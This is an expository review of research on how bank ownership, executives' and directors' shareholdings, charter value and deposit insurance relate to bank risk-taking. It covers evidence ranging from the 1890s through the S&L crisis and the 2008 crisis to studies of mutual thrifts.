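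Savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and made mostly mortgage loans, were an extreme case. When interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the mortgages they already held lost much of their value. Many S&Ls had little capital or charter value left, and used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial real estate. A large number failed, and taxpayers had to rescue the insurance fund.

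Regulation can also reduce charter value. González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, examined 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under stricter regulation had lower charter values and more incentive to take risks. This is compatible with Keeley's account, since regulation raises a bank's expected profits when it keeps competitors out but lowers them when it bars the bank from profitable business.

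### Owners and managers in the 1980s

Deposit insurance and charter value affect how much risk a bank's owners want. Its managers may want less, for fear of losing their jobs. A bank where owners have more control should therefore take more risk than one run by managers who own few shares.

Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, found that shareholder-controlled US banks took significantly more risk than manager-controlled ones between 1979 and 1982. According to Demsetz and colleagues, the study found that the risk specific to a bank rose with the percentage of its stock that insiders held.

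Saunders and colleagues had predicted that deregulation would widen the gap, because strict rules give owners and managers few choices to disagree about. In 1980 Congress voted to phase out the ceilings on deposit interest and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Banks could now bid for more insured money and lend it more freely, while their charters were losing value. But interest rates also swung sharply in these years and the economy went through a deep recession, so deregulation may not explain the whole gap.

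Regulators can also penalize risk-taking. Cebenoyan, Cooperman and Register argued in *Deregulation, Reregulation, Equity Ownership, and S&L Risk-Taking* that the effect of managers' stock ownership on risk-taking at savings and loans (S&Ls) depends on whether the subsidy from deposit insurance outweighs these penalties. Their evidence on insolvency risk supported this.

Gorton and Rosen (1995), in *Corporate Control, Portfolio Choice, and the Decline of Banking*, blamed managers for the risky lending of the 1980s. In their model, a manager chooses between safe and risky loans. Shareholders can see which he chose, but not whether his lending opportunities were good. They can dismiss him, then hire someone else or take their money out of banking. He receives a private benefit as long as he keeps the job.

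In this model, a mediocre bank manager can keep his job by being cautious as long as the industry is healthy. When the industry is declining, most managers have poor lending opportunities, and caution may reveal this to shareholders. A manager with no good loans to make may therefore make risky ones to hide that fact. Shareholders would prefer safe loans, so giving the manager a very large stake makes him more careful. A moderate stake can make him take more risk, because it makes him harder to remove but he still bears little of the loss. Risk should therefore rise and then fall as insiders own more of the bank.

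Gorton and Rosen found such a pattern at large bank holding companies and concluded that entrenched managers mattered more than deposit insurance. But the banks they studied had adequate capital. Owners of a nearly insolvent bank have much more to gain from a gamble, and Gorton and Rosen acknowledge that owners' and managers' interests may then coincide. Entrenched managers could therefore explain the risk-taking at large banks that were still sound, while deposit insurance could explain it at the S&Ls.

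### When charter value and ownership interact

Demsetz and colleagues tested charter value and insiders' stakes together. They measured risk by the volatility of a bank's share price, and charter value by a version of Tobin's Q that used the book value of tangible assets in place of replacement cost. This ratio averaged 1.02, so investors valued a typical bank at slightly more than its assets had cost. A bank whose ratio was one standard deviation (0.04) higher had about 7% less risk.

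Among banks with a below-median charter value, those whose insiders owned some stock took about 20% more risk than those whose insiders owned none. At banks with more valuable charters, insider ownership made no clear difference to risk, as we would expect if owners and managers both had a lot to lose from failure.

Once insiders owned any stock, the size of their stake had little effect. Among banks with less valuable charters, risk fell when insiders held more than 40%, but this may be because those banks were small. It is odd that a tiny holding should change behaviour so much when a larger one adds little. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that banks with some insider stock may simply be the ones that tie managers' pay to performance in some way. The result also rests on few cases, since only about 4% of the sample had both a low charter value and no insider stock. Most of these banks added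 insider stock within a year, however, and their risk then rose.

### Large owners in 48 countries

Most of these US banks had no dominant shareholder. Elsewhere, a family, a company or the state often controls a large bank. *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2008) uses data on up to 296 banks in 48 countries, taking the ten largest listed banks in each country where possible. It defines a large owner as a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes in 2001. In the average country, 71% of the banks had a large owner, but fewer than 10% did in the United States, Canada and Ireland.

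They then measured the largest owner's cash-flow rights, the share of the bank's profits that reaches that owner. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a bank has cash-flow rights of 30%. Their main measure of risk was the z-score, which measures a bank's distance from insolvency. They calculated it from each bank's accounts for 1996 to 2001.

Laeven and Levine found that banks were riskier where the largest owner had greater cash-flow rights. When those rights were one standard deviation (28 percentage points) higher, a bank's z-score, the number of standard deviations its profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital, was about a third lower. For a typical bank, that meant a z-score of about 11 instead of 16. When they compared banks only with others in the same country, the relation was about half as strong and just missed significance at the 5% level, so some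 of the original difference must come from countries that have both risky banks and concentrated ownership.

Laeven and Levine also tried to address endogeneity by predicting each bank's ownership from the average at other banks in its country. This gave an even larger effect, but weak courts or an unstable economy could make all of a country's banks both riskier and more concentrated in ownership. They argue that this is unlikely, because ownership hardly changed between 2001 and 2005 and the results held when they adjusted for the volatility of national income. They still call the findings initial and descriptive. The comparison of banks within countries is more convincing than this estimate.

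According to the theory behind the study, owners with most of their wealth in the bank should be more careful than owners who keep most of it elsewhere. Laeven and Levine had no data on owners' other wealth, so they checked whether banks took less risk when an owner had a very large stake or when a founder's family was on the board. They found no sign of it. These checks are weak, because a billionaire can own half of a bank and still have most of his money in other businesses.

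Large owners also mattered less where the law protected small shareholders well. In the countries with the strongest protection, greater cash-flow rights were not associated with significantly more risk. Laeven and Levine attribute this to small shareholders' ability in those countries to press managers to take risks without a large owner's help. Bank managers there may therefore be no more cautious without a large owner than with one.

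### The same rules under different owners

Laeven and Levine then examined how a bank's ownership changed the relation between risk and three kinds of regulation. The table compares a bank with no large owner to one whose largest owner receives half the profits. Each row shows the change in risk, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the regulation.

| Regulation | Bank with no large owner | Bank whose largest owner has 50% |
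|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | Risk lower by 0.3 | Risk higher by 0.2 |
| Tighter limits on business other than lending | No significant change | Risk higher by 0.4 |
| Deposit insurance | No significant change | Risk higher by 0.4 |

At the bank with the large owner, going from no deposit insurance to having it corresponds to an increase in risk of about one standard deviation. The reported figure is smaller because it is for a one-standard-deviation change in the insurance variable, which is only 0.41, whereas a country that introduces insurance moves from 0 to 1.

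The result for capital rules is surprising because regulators impose them to make owners bear more of the losses. But a bank can meet a capital requirement by selling shares to other investors, without the dominant owner putting more of his own money at risk. The requirement also makes the bank less profitable to own, and he may try to recover the lost return by choosing riskier assets. Limits on securities, insurance or property business can have the same effect. A manager with few shares has less reason to respond this way because little of the lost profit would have gone to him.

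These are again correlations across countries, and governments may write strict rules because their banks are already risky. But that would not easily explain why the same national rules go with more risk at some banks and less at others, so this pattern is better evidence for the theory than the simple relation between large owners and risk. It doesn't show that the extra risk was excessive, and Laeven and Levine don't claim to know how much risk a bank should take.

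### American banks before deposit insurance

In the 1890s, US banks had no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to them in a panic, and the government almost never rescued one. In *Corporate Governance and Risk Management at Unprotected Banks*, Calomiris and Carlson (2014) studied all 206 national (federally chartered) banks in 37 cities, mostly in the West and South, the regions that suffered most in the Panic of 1893. They took data on ownership, salaries and loan quality from the reports of federal examiners who visited shortly before the panic, and most of the balance-sheet figures from the banks' own filings of September 1892.

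On average, a bank's president, vice-president and cashier together owned about a quarter of its stock. At nearly 10% of the banks they owned at least half, and at about 30% they owned less than 6%. Calomiris and Carlson related these stakes to several measures of risk, adjusting for outside directors' holdings, the bank's age and features of its city.

Banks whose managers owned more of the stock were safer on every measure. They were less likely to rely on expensive short-term borrowing from other banks, made fewer loans against real estate and had fewer troubled loans. Troubled loans averaged 9% of all loans, and the share was about 1.5 percentage points lower at a bank whose managers owned 37% than at one whose managers owned 8%. The results for borrowing and repossessed property were significant at the 5% level, and the others only at the 10% level.

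Between October 1892 and the end of 1893, 29% of the banks suspended business, failed or chose to liquidate. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the bank with the 37% stake was about nine percentage points less likely to close than the one with 8%. This difference appears only after statistical adjustments. When Calomiris and Carlson sorted the banks into four groups by managers' ownership and board oversight without these adjustments, between 25% and 33% of each group closed, and the differences were not significant.

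To deal with endogeneity, Calomiris and Carlson used changes of bank president between 1882 and 1892. New presidents usually owned less stock than their predecessors, and where the cause of the change was known, it was mostly the predecessor's death or serious illness. Where turnover had reduced managers' stakes, banks were again more likely to borrow from other banks and to close, though the result for closure was significant only at the 10% level. The estimates for the other measures of risk were too imprecise to support a conclusion, and the one for expected losses changed sign. They found a cause for only 37 of the 137 changes, so some presidents may have left because their banks were in trouble.

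Where managers held large stakes, boards used fewer formal controls, such as monthly meetings and a loan committee with an outside director. These managers paid themselves higher salaries relative to the bank's assets and received more of the loans that went to insiders. They also ran their banks with less capital but more cash. Calomiris and Carlson suggest that cash reassured depositors, who could see it and would receive it if the loans went bad. The managers were careful with the bank's solvency but generous to themselves, so a single measure of good governance would not capture both traits.

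### Who bears the loss

In 1893 depositors could lose their savings, so they had good reason to withdraw them from a bank that looked reckless. A manager who owned much of such a bank would then lose both his funding and his investment. Insured depositors have no reason to leave, so an owner can take risks for longer with the insurer's money. This could explain why large ownership stakes were associated with caution in the 1890s and with risk-taking in most of the later studies.

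But the studies differ in too many other ways for the contrast to isolate the effect of insurance:

- Calomiris and Carlson measured the stakes of managers, who probably had much of their wealth in the bank. Laeven and Levine measured the stake of the largest owner, who was a senior manager at only 35% of their banks.
- Capital averaged 33% of assets at the banks of the 1890s, about four times the figure for the US holding companies a century later. Owners with that much to lose have less reason to gamble even if someone insures the deposits.
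- Shareholders of national banks also owed an extra payment if the bank failed.
- The older banks each had a single office and lent heavily to their own insiders. *Bank Risk and the Democratization of Stockholding* cites evidence that some New England banks lent almost exclusively to directors and large stockholders, and notes that ownership may have worked differently there for this reason.

Comparisons within each study hold more of these things constant. Laeven and Levine found that deposit insurance was associated with more risk only where there was a powerful owner, which supports the idea that who bears the loss matters. But Calomiris and Carlson found that uninsured banks could also take more risk when a large shareholder was not a manager. At about a fifth of the banks they studied, an outside director owned more stock than any of the three top managers. Those banks lent more against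 real estate and were more likely to close in the panic. Such a director could spread his wealth over other investments and had no job at the bank to lose, so even without deposit insurance he may have had less to fear from its failure than its president did.

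## Bank executives' and directors' stakes in the 2008 crisis

In 2007 and 2008, losses on mortgages ruined or badly weakened many US banks. Critics quickly blamed bankers' pay. The economist Alan Blinder, for example, argued that top executives had a strong incentive to gamble, because success would make them extremely rich and failure would still leave them rich. If the problem was that executives had too little to lose, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money in the stock should have done better in the crisis.

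### Chief executives with more at stake

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this prediction on 98 US financial companies, mostly commercial banks but also investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. They had complete data on the chief executive's pay and holdings at the end of 2006 for 95 of these companies. The banks looked healthy then. None had lost money that year, and the lowest Tier 1 ratio (capital divided by assets weighted for risk) was 5.7%, above the required minimum of 4%. By December 2008, other companies had acquired twelve of the 95, and six more had gone bankrupt or lost their stock-exchange listing.

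The banks' chief executives had a lot to lose. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and holdings were typically worth about eight times annual pay. The median chief executive gained about $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained, compared with $4.36 at large US companies in 1996. James Cayne's stake in Bear Stearns was worth $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld's stake in Lehman was worth $912 million.

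Fahlenbrach and Stulz used two measures of how closely each chief executive's interests matched the shareholders'. These were his delta in dollars and the percentage of the bank he owned, counting his options as the equivalent number of shares. They also calculated his vega, because critics blamed options for excessive risk, and the ratio of his cash bonus to his salary, because critics blamed bonuses for short-sightedness. They compared these figures with each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008 and its profits up to September 2008.

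Banks whose chief executives had a higher delta did worse. A delta one standard deviation higher, or nearly five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. These estimates control for the bank's size, valuation and earlier results. The relation with share returns was significant only at the 10% level, but it was slightly stronger when investment banks were excluded, so the huge losses of executives like Cayne and Fuld don't explain it.

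The chief executive's percentage ownership of the bank was not clearly related to share returns. Among the commercial banks alone, higher ownership was associated with lower profits. The paper's text once describes this relation as positive, but the estimate in its table is negative. Vega did not predict worse returns or profits. Banks that paid large cash bonuses had lower share returns, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for size and valuation. The incentives of the next four executives did not predict how a bank fared either.

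Capital made a clearer difference. Banks with a Tier 1 ratio one percentage point higher had share returns nearly four points higher. Banks that investors valued less relative to their book value also did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that banks with little franchise value took more risk, which fits Keeley's account of the 1980s.

The stakes may have been a result of the banks' strategies rather than a cause. If a bank had boomed on mortgage lending since 2003, its share price would have been higher by the end of 2006, making its chief executive's shares worth more, and the bank would also have had more to lose when the mortgages went bad. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for the share return in 2006 and for the bank's valuation, but these adjustments may not capture a boom of several years. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owns changes much less with the share price,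 and it was more weakly related to share returns, as one would expect if this problem explains some of the result.

### A losing bet or a bad bet

Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives' incentives were not badly aligned with shareholders' interests. In their view, those with more at stake tried harder to raise the share price, and took on mortgages and other exposures that they expected to be profitable and welcomed by investors, but that then did very badly.

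A risky strategy can be good for shareholders and still look terrible after a crisis. Suppose a bold strategy earns 12% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 60% in the other, while a careful one earns 6% every year. The bold strategy earns 8.4% a year on average, so diversified shareholders would prefer it. But in the bad year, the bold banks do 66 percentage points worse than the careful ones. A researcher who looked only at that year couldn't tell whether the bold strategy had been a mistake. The study covers 95 banks but only one crisis, in which the same fall in house prices hit many of them at once.

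To learn what bank chief executives had expected, Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined their trades in their own banks' shares. A chief executive who knew that his bank's strategy would fail should have sold. Of the 80 they could follow, more than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 and 2008, apart from those made when exercising options. None reported hedging his shares, although the law required disclosure of such transactions.

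The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares, about half their value. The median loss was $5.1 million, or roughly two years of the median chief executive's pay. Options lost value too, with about 70% of those granted before 2007 out of the money at the end of 2008, up from 12% two years earlier.

This is good evidence that most chief executives did not expect a crash in 2007 or 2008, but it doesn't cover what they did earlier. *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures* (Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch, 2016) cites later research by Cziraki suggesting that some bank managers may have adjusted their holdings as early as mid-2006, when house prices started to fall. Fahlenbrach and Stulz started from the stakes executives held at the end of 2006, which any earlier sales would already have reduced.

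### Money taken out before the collapse

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that the executives' losses when the banks collapsed were only part of their financial results. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. The executives made money over the whole period, even after their remaining shares collapsed in value.

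*CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* (Luo and Song, 2012) summarizes the argument Bebchuk drew from this. Executives who can sell shares regularly have a reason to raise profits now, even if the bank builds up hidden risks that could destroy it later. They collect part of the gain each year, and if the bank fails, the remaining shareholders bear the loss. Stulz and Bebchuk debated the question on a World Bank blog in 2012, and most readers who voted sided with Bebchuk.

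Bhagat and Bolton (2011) looked at more banks and, according to Luo and Song, found that the chief executives of the large banks that the US government rescued first had taken out much more between 2000 and 2008 than they lost in 2008. They had also taken out much more than chief executives whose banks received help later or not at all, while their shareholders had earned less. Chief executives usually sold shares when they exercised options, and shares from options accounted for as much as a third of the value of their sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz left sales that accompanied option exercises out of their estimates because they wanted to know whether executives had sold shares they already owned.

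The comparison between banks is suggestive, but bank size could also explain it. The first banks to be rescued were among the largest, and executives at large banks receive more stock, so they have more to sell. Selling is also normal for someone with most of their wealth in one company. The sales therefore don't show that an executive planned to leave the losses to others.

### Whether large losses rule out bad incentives

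Taking the risks that lead to a collapse can be in an executive's self-interest, even if she ends up losing a fortune. Suppose, using invented figures, that she must choose a strategy for the next eight years.

| $ million | Careful strategy | Risky strategy, ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from bonuses and share sales | 40 | 120 |
| Highest value of the shares she kept | 50 | 100 |
| Final value of the shares she kept | 50 | 0 |
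| Total at the end | 90 | 120 |

The collapse costs her $100 million, yet she ends up $30 million richer than if she had been careful. She would choose the risky strategy even if she knew that the bank would collapse at some point after the eighth year's bonus, as long as she didn't know the exact date. If she knew the date, she would sell her remaining shares first and finish with up to $220 million. Her failure to sell therefore shows that she didn't foresee the date, but not that she thought the strategy was safe. Luo and Song similarly object to Fahlenbrach and Stulz that an executive surprised by a crisis may still have known that a large loss was possible.

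So final losses alone can't settle the question. The right comparison is with what the executive would have earned from a more careful strategy, which nobody can observe. Bebchuk and his co-authors showed that executives at two banks ended up with more than they started with, but not that they earned more than they would have from a more careful strategy.

Cash that executives had already taken also gave them no further reason to gamble. By the end of 2006, Cayne's remaining stake was worth more than $1 billion, so he had a great deal of money to lose if the bank collapsed in 2007. The prospect of regular bonuses and share sales better explains why a bank adopted a risky strategy in the early 2000s than why it kept to that strategy when house prices were already falling.

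At a more typical bank, bonuses probably couldn't make up for the loss. The median chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample received a cash bonus of about $640,000 for 2006. Eight such bonuses would equal the median loss of $5.1 million, and he would have earned some bonus under a careful strategy too. Share sales could close the gap, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz did not add up sales from earlier years. On the available figures, the argument about cashing out is strongest for the chief executives of the largest banks, whose failure could also do the most damage to everyone else.

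### Options and the direction of causation

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that vega made results worse, but their measure of vega may miss much of the incentive to take risk. The measure covers only options, although they acknowledge that shares in a heavily indebted bank may also gain from volatility. Most of the options were well in the money at the end of 2006, which made them more like shares.

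Chesney and colleagues (2011), cited by Luo and Song, used a measure designed for indebted companies. They calculated how much chief executives would gain if their company's assets, rather than its share price, became more volatile. This incentive predicted how much banks wrote off in the crisis, while the usual vega did not. Tung and Wang (2011), also cited by Luo and Song, found that stock and option incentives no longer predicted results once they accounted for inside debt.

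Luo and Song used a simpler measure, the value of the chief executive's options. They followed 242 listed banks from 1993 to 2011 and found that banks took more risk where the chief executive received or held more options. These banks did more business in complex securities and made riskier loans, but earned neither higher profits nor higher share returns. If these findings are right, the extra risk was bad for shareholders even over a long period that included good years.

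In the crisis, banks whose chief executives held more options took more risk, were more likely to fail and had worse results. This pattern came only from exercisable options, which the chief executive could already turn into shares and sell. Luo and Song took this as support for making executives wait longer, since someone who can cash in at any time has less reason to care what happens in five years. But an effect from options that couldn't yet be exercised would be hard to detect, because the average chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample held only $3.2 million of them, compared with $17.4 million of exercisable options.

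A chief executive with a large holding of exercisable options has also chosen not to cash them in. Fahlenbrach and Stulz regard this as a sign that he expected the share price to hold up. Unusually optimistic chief executives might both run riskier banks and leave more options unexercised. Options also have a delta as well as a vega, so a result based on their total value may partly repeat the finding that banks did worse where the chief executive's delta was high.

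Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) asked whether riskier companies pay more. Suppose two banks offer the same job, with half the pay in stock. A risk-averse manager might accept $2.2 million from the bank with a steady share price, but insist on $3 million from the one with a volatile price, because that stock is less reliable pay. The riskier bank then pays more even if pay has no effect on the risks it takes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite a 2009 draft of the study, which found that banks' risk was related to how much they paid relative to their size.

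The same reasoning could apply to stakes. If riskier banks pay more, and much of that pay is in stock, their chief executives will build up larger holdings over the years. They would then have had higher deltas in 2006, and their banks would have had worse returns in the crisis, even if the stakes did not affect the executives' decisions. Unlike the best studies of ordinary companies, none of these studies used an outside event that changed some stakes but not others.

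### Losses for shareholders and damage to the financial system

Results for whole boards and owners are similar to those for chief executives. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), whose findings Berger and colleagues summarize, studied large listed banks in many countries. They found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis, and that banks with a larger controlling shareholder were riskier. Gropp and Köhler (2010) found that banks controlled by their owners took more risk and lost more than banks controlled by their managers. Laeven and Levine had found similar results before the crisis. Boards that serve shareholders well in ordinary times may accept risks that diversified shareholders want, and they may also have misjudged those risks.

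A fall in a bank's share price measures harm to shareholders, which can differ greatly from harm to the financial system. A bank whose shares lose half their value may still repay every depositor and keep lending. Another bank's shareholders may keep some of their money only because taxpayers rescued it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked separately at the 54 banks in their sample that received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the US government's rescue fund. For these banks, they used profits up to September 2008 instead of share returns, because the rescue might have raised the share price.

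The relation between the chief executive's delta and profits did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the rescued banks and the others, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it was the same. For return on equity, the estimated relation was only about a quarter as strong at the rescued banks. Receiving TARP money is also only a rough guide to a bank's importance, since some recipients were fairly small.

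A bet that is reasonable for a bank's owners can still damage the financial system, just as a project can be worthwhile for a company's owners even if it may harm outsiders. For a bank, those outsiders are the deposit insurer, taxpayers and other businesses.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's claim that poor alignment with shareholders did not cause the crisis leaves open whether bankers had the right incentives for the public. They cite earlier research suggesting that closer alignment at insured banks could make the financial system less stable. Bebchuk likewise complained that bankers' pay took no account of losses to anyone but shareholders. He and they disagree about whether executives served their shareholders, but both accounts are consistent with executives having too little reason to protect the financial system.

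### Which banks failed

Bank failure reflects harm to outsiders more closely than the share price does, because a failed bank usually leaves losses for the deposit insurer. Berger and colleagues compared 85 US commercial banks that failed by September 2010 with 256 that survived. They looked separately at the stakes of outside directors, chief executives, other chief officers such as the chief financial officer, and lower-level managers, most of them vice-presidents.

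All four groups owned more of the failed banks.

| Average share of the bank owned by | Surviving banks | Failed banks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | 7.6% | 16.6% |
| Chief executive | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Other chief officers | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Lower-level managers | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The failed banks were also much smaller and had lent more for construction and property development, 26% of their assets compared with 7%. Insiders tend to own more of small banks, so the raw figures are not a fair comparison. Berger and colleagues adjusted for these and many other features, including capital, bad loans, pay and local house prices. They measured everything one year before a failure, two years before, and at the end of 2006.

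The conclusions about outside directors changed between drafts of *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures*. The abstract of a July 2012 draft linked larger shareholdings by outside directors to fewer failures. The December draft (Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch, 2012) reported no direct effect of shares held by outside directors or chief officers. Only lower-level managers' shares were associated with more failures, especially where chief officers also held a lot of stock. The version published in 2016 emphasizes shares held by everyone below the chief executive.

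The tables in the published version suggest why the claim about outside directors did not last.

| Outside directors' shares | One year before failure | Two years before | End of 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | Fewer failures | No clear relation | No clear relation |
| Larger three-quarters of banks | Fewer failures | Fewer failures (10% level) | Fewer failures (10% level) |
| Smallest quarter of banks | No clear relation | No clear relation | No clear relation |

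Across all banks, larger directors' holdings were associated with fewer failures only when the holdings were measured in the year before the failure. By then many of the banks that failed were visibly in trouble, and directors who expected failure may have sold their shares. Berger and colleagues warn that such sales by managers could make large stakes look protective. A struggling bank might also have sold new shares to outside investors, which would have reduced the directors' percentage. The figures for the end of 2006 are less affected by these problems, and across all banks they show no clear relation between holdings and failure.

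There is only weak evidence that directors' shares helped at the larger banks even when measured at the end of 2006. The data for that date cover only 192 banks, 48 of which failed, and the main analysis uses about 40 explanatory variables. With so many variables and so few failures, a few unusual banks can change the result.

Other figures in the published tables go against the idea that outside directors' stakes made banks safer. Banks where outside directors had larger stakes at the end of 2006 later had significantly more bad loans, both on average and in their worst quarter. Banks were also more likely to fail if their outside directors' options were worth more in dollars. This held at all three times the options were measured, although Berger and colleagues describe the dollar value of options as mostly unrelated to failure. The options result is weak evidence, because the average outside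 director's options were worth only about $3,400, which suggests that few directors had any. The relation also disappeared when options were measured relative to the bank's assets.

The change in the results for executives is easier to explain. In December 2012, Berger and colleagues counted chief executives together with the other chief officers, which hid a difference between them. When they separated the two groups, larger holdings by the other chief officers went with more failures at all three times, while chief executives' holdings had no clear relation with failure. At the smallest banks and at unlisted ones, larger holdings by chief executives went with fewer failures, though this was significant only at the 10% level and not in the last year before failure. Calomiris and Carlson found something similar at small banks in the 1890s.

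Larger shareholdings by lower-level managers were also associated with more failures at all three times. Berger and colleagues report that doubling these holdings raised the probability of failure by 5.4 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average probability of 1.4% per quarter. A rough calculation from their main estimate for the year before failure suggests that the odds of failure were about 45% higher at a bank whose lower-level managers owned 16% of the shares than at one where they owned 3%.

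Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to deposit insurance and reputation. Managers who own stock gain from risks whose losses the insurer partly covers. But when a bank fails, the public blames the chief executive, while a vice-president can move quietly to another job. Berger and colleagues add that chief executives may find it hard to monitor lower-level managers at a larger bank. Consistent with this, the relation appeared mainly at larger and listed banks.

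However, some of the lower-level managers who owned these large stakes may have been founders or members of an owning family rather than ordinary employees. Lower-level managers' holdings varied enormously among the failed banks, so a few banks where they owned most of the stock probably raised the average. Berger and colleagues found ownership data for 34% of the failed banks but only 6% of the survivors, although a statistical correction for this gave similar results.

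Bank failure is also an imperfect measure of harm in 2008. The failed banks had average assets of about $1 billion, compared with a median of $15.5 billion in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. No commercial bank with more than $50 billion of assets failed, perhaps because the government supported the largest ones. A study of failures therefore includes small banks that closed but counts a large bank that needed a rescue as a survivor.

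Most of the evidence from the crisis concerns executives. It gives little support to the idea that larger stakes made banks safer, and almost none of it separates outside directors' holdings from everyone else's.

| Study | Who held the stake | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | Chief executives, by delta in dollars | Share returns and profits in the crisis | Worse with a higher delta |
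| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | Chief executives, by vega | Share returns and profits in the crisis | No clear relation |
| Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann | Top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman | Executives' own gains, 2000–2008 | Gains overall, despite large final losses |
| Bhagat and Bolton | Chief executives of the large banks rescued first | Money taken out, 2000–2008, compared with losses in 2008 | Took out much more than they lost |
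| Luo and Song | Chief executives with exercisable options | Risk, failure and performance in the crisis | Worse with more options |
| Beltratti and Stulz | Controlling shareholders | Bank risk | Riskier with a larger stake |
| Berger and colleagues | Outside directors with shares | Failure | Fewer failures one year ahead; no clear relation earlier, except weakly at larger banks |
| Berger and colleagues | Chief executives with shares | Failure | No clear relation overall |
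| Berger and colleagues | Other chief officers and lower-level managers with shares | Failure | More failures with larger stakes |

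## What happens when overseers have no stake

Even if larger stakes didn't make banks safer in 2008, overseers with no stake might not have done better. Their decisions would probably depend on what else they want and how much they know. Researchers can test this by studying institutions whose overseers own little or nothing of them, including savings institutions owned by their depositors, banks under political control, and companies owned by charitable foundations.

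### Savings institutions without shareholders

Thrifts are US savings banks and savings and loan associations (S&Ls). Some have shareholders. Others are mutuals, which belong to their depositors and have no stock for managers or directors to own. Both kinds operate under the same regulations, which makes them easier to compare than most institutions with different forms of ownership.

In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) predicted that stock thrifts would take more risk than mutuals. Shareholders in a stock thrift can gain from risk shifting, but in a mutual the depositors are also the owners, so they gain nothing by shifting value from one group to the other. Between 1982 and 1988, the profits of stock thrifts did vary more than those of mutuals. When mutuals converted to stock ownership, they invested more in risky assets and their profits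 became more variable.

Esty also followed two similar thrifts in *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*. One adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted to stock ownership. The strategy eventually ruined the thrift, but its controlling shareholders had already received large payouts.

Conversions from mutual to stock ownership are better evidence than a simple comparison of the two groups, because they show the same institution under both kinds of ownership. But thrifts chose whether to convert. Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied New England thrifts in 1992 and found that those that converted in 1986 and 1987 had made more risky loans than the mutuals even before converting. The gap then widened. By 1990, the converted thrifts were losing 2.1% of their loans a year, compared with 0.8% at the mutuals. Of the 468 thrifts that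 existed in 1983, 11% of those with stock and 4% of the mutuals had failed by the time she wrote.

The converted thrifts failed more often even though selling stock had given them extra capital. Simons thinks they grew too fast because they had to earn a return for their new shareholders. Managers and directors also acquired a stake, typically buying 20% of the shares sold in a conversion, while fewer than 5% of depositors bought any. Because a conversion brings in new capital, outside shareholders and insiders' stakes at once, the data can't show which of them led to the losses.

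*Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* found that thrifts reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates when they converted, so conversion did not increase every kind of risk.

A change in government policy gives some evidence about why stock thrifts took more risk. During the 1980s, the insurer of S&Ls often gave failed institutions money to stay open, which let shareholders keep something. In 1989 the government replaced the insurer with an agency that could only close or sell failed institutions. In *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022), Sharma found that stock S&Ls then moved towards safer assets relative to mutuals. They held more securities and made fewer loans on apartment buildings, though their construction lending rose slightly. Mutuals changed little, as one would expect if deposit insurance protected their owners both before and after 1989.

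Congress also tightened the regulation of S&Ls in 1989. Sharma's comparison removes the effect of the new rules only if they affected both kinds of S&L equally, and stock S&Ls may have had to change more because they had taken more risk. Still, the result suggests that shareholders become more careful when they expect to lose everything if the firm fails.

### Why mutuals were safer

Mutuals were safer in the next crisis too. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, followed 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets each. Between 2007 and 2013, 11.5% of the stock thrifts failed, compared with 2.3% of the mutuals.

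Part of the gap came from loans to property developers. Among thrifts supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision, 55 stock thrifts but only three mutuals had more than 20% of their assets in construction and land loans. Of those 55 stock thrifts, 16 failed. Mutuals still failed less often after adjustment for these loans, capital, earnings and the local economy. The model predicts a 2.5% chance of failure for a thrift that was average in every respect, and 4.4% if that thrift is treated as a stock thrift.

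Balla and colleagues also found that during the boom, from 2001 to 2006, mutuals increased their construction lending less than stock thrifts did, grew more slowly and relied less on brokered deposits, which can be withdrawn quickly. Mutuals also had higher z-scores, which measure distance from insolvency, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many stock thrifts that disappeared in mergers.

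The managers of a mutual own no stock, but they have a personal interest in its survival. Depositors either rarely vote or hand their votes to management, and nobody can buy up stock to replace the managers, so they can expect to keep their jobs as long as the mutual stays out of trouble. They would lose years of salary if it failed and make no capital gain if it succeeded. Their caution therefore looks more like that of the manager who can't replace her job than that of a disinterested overseer.

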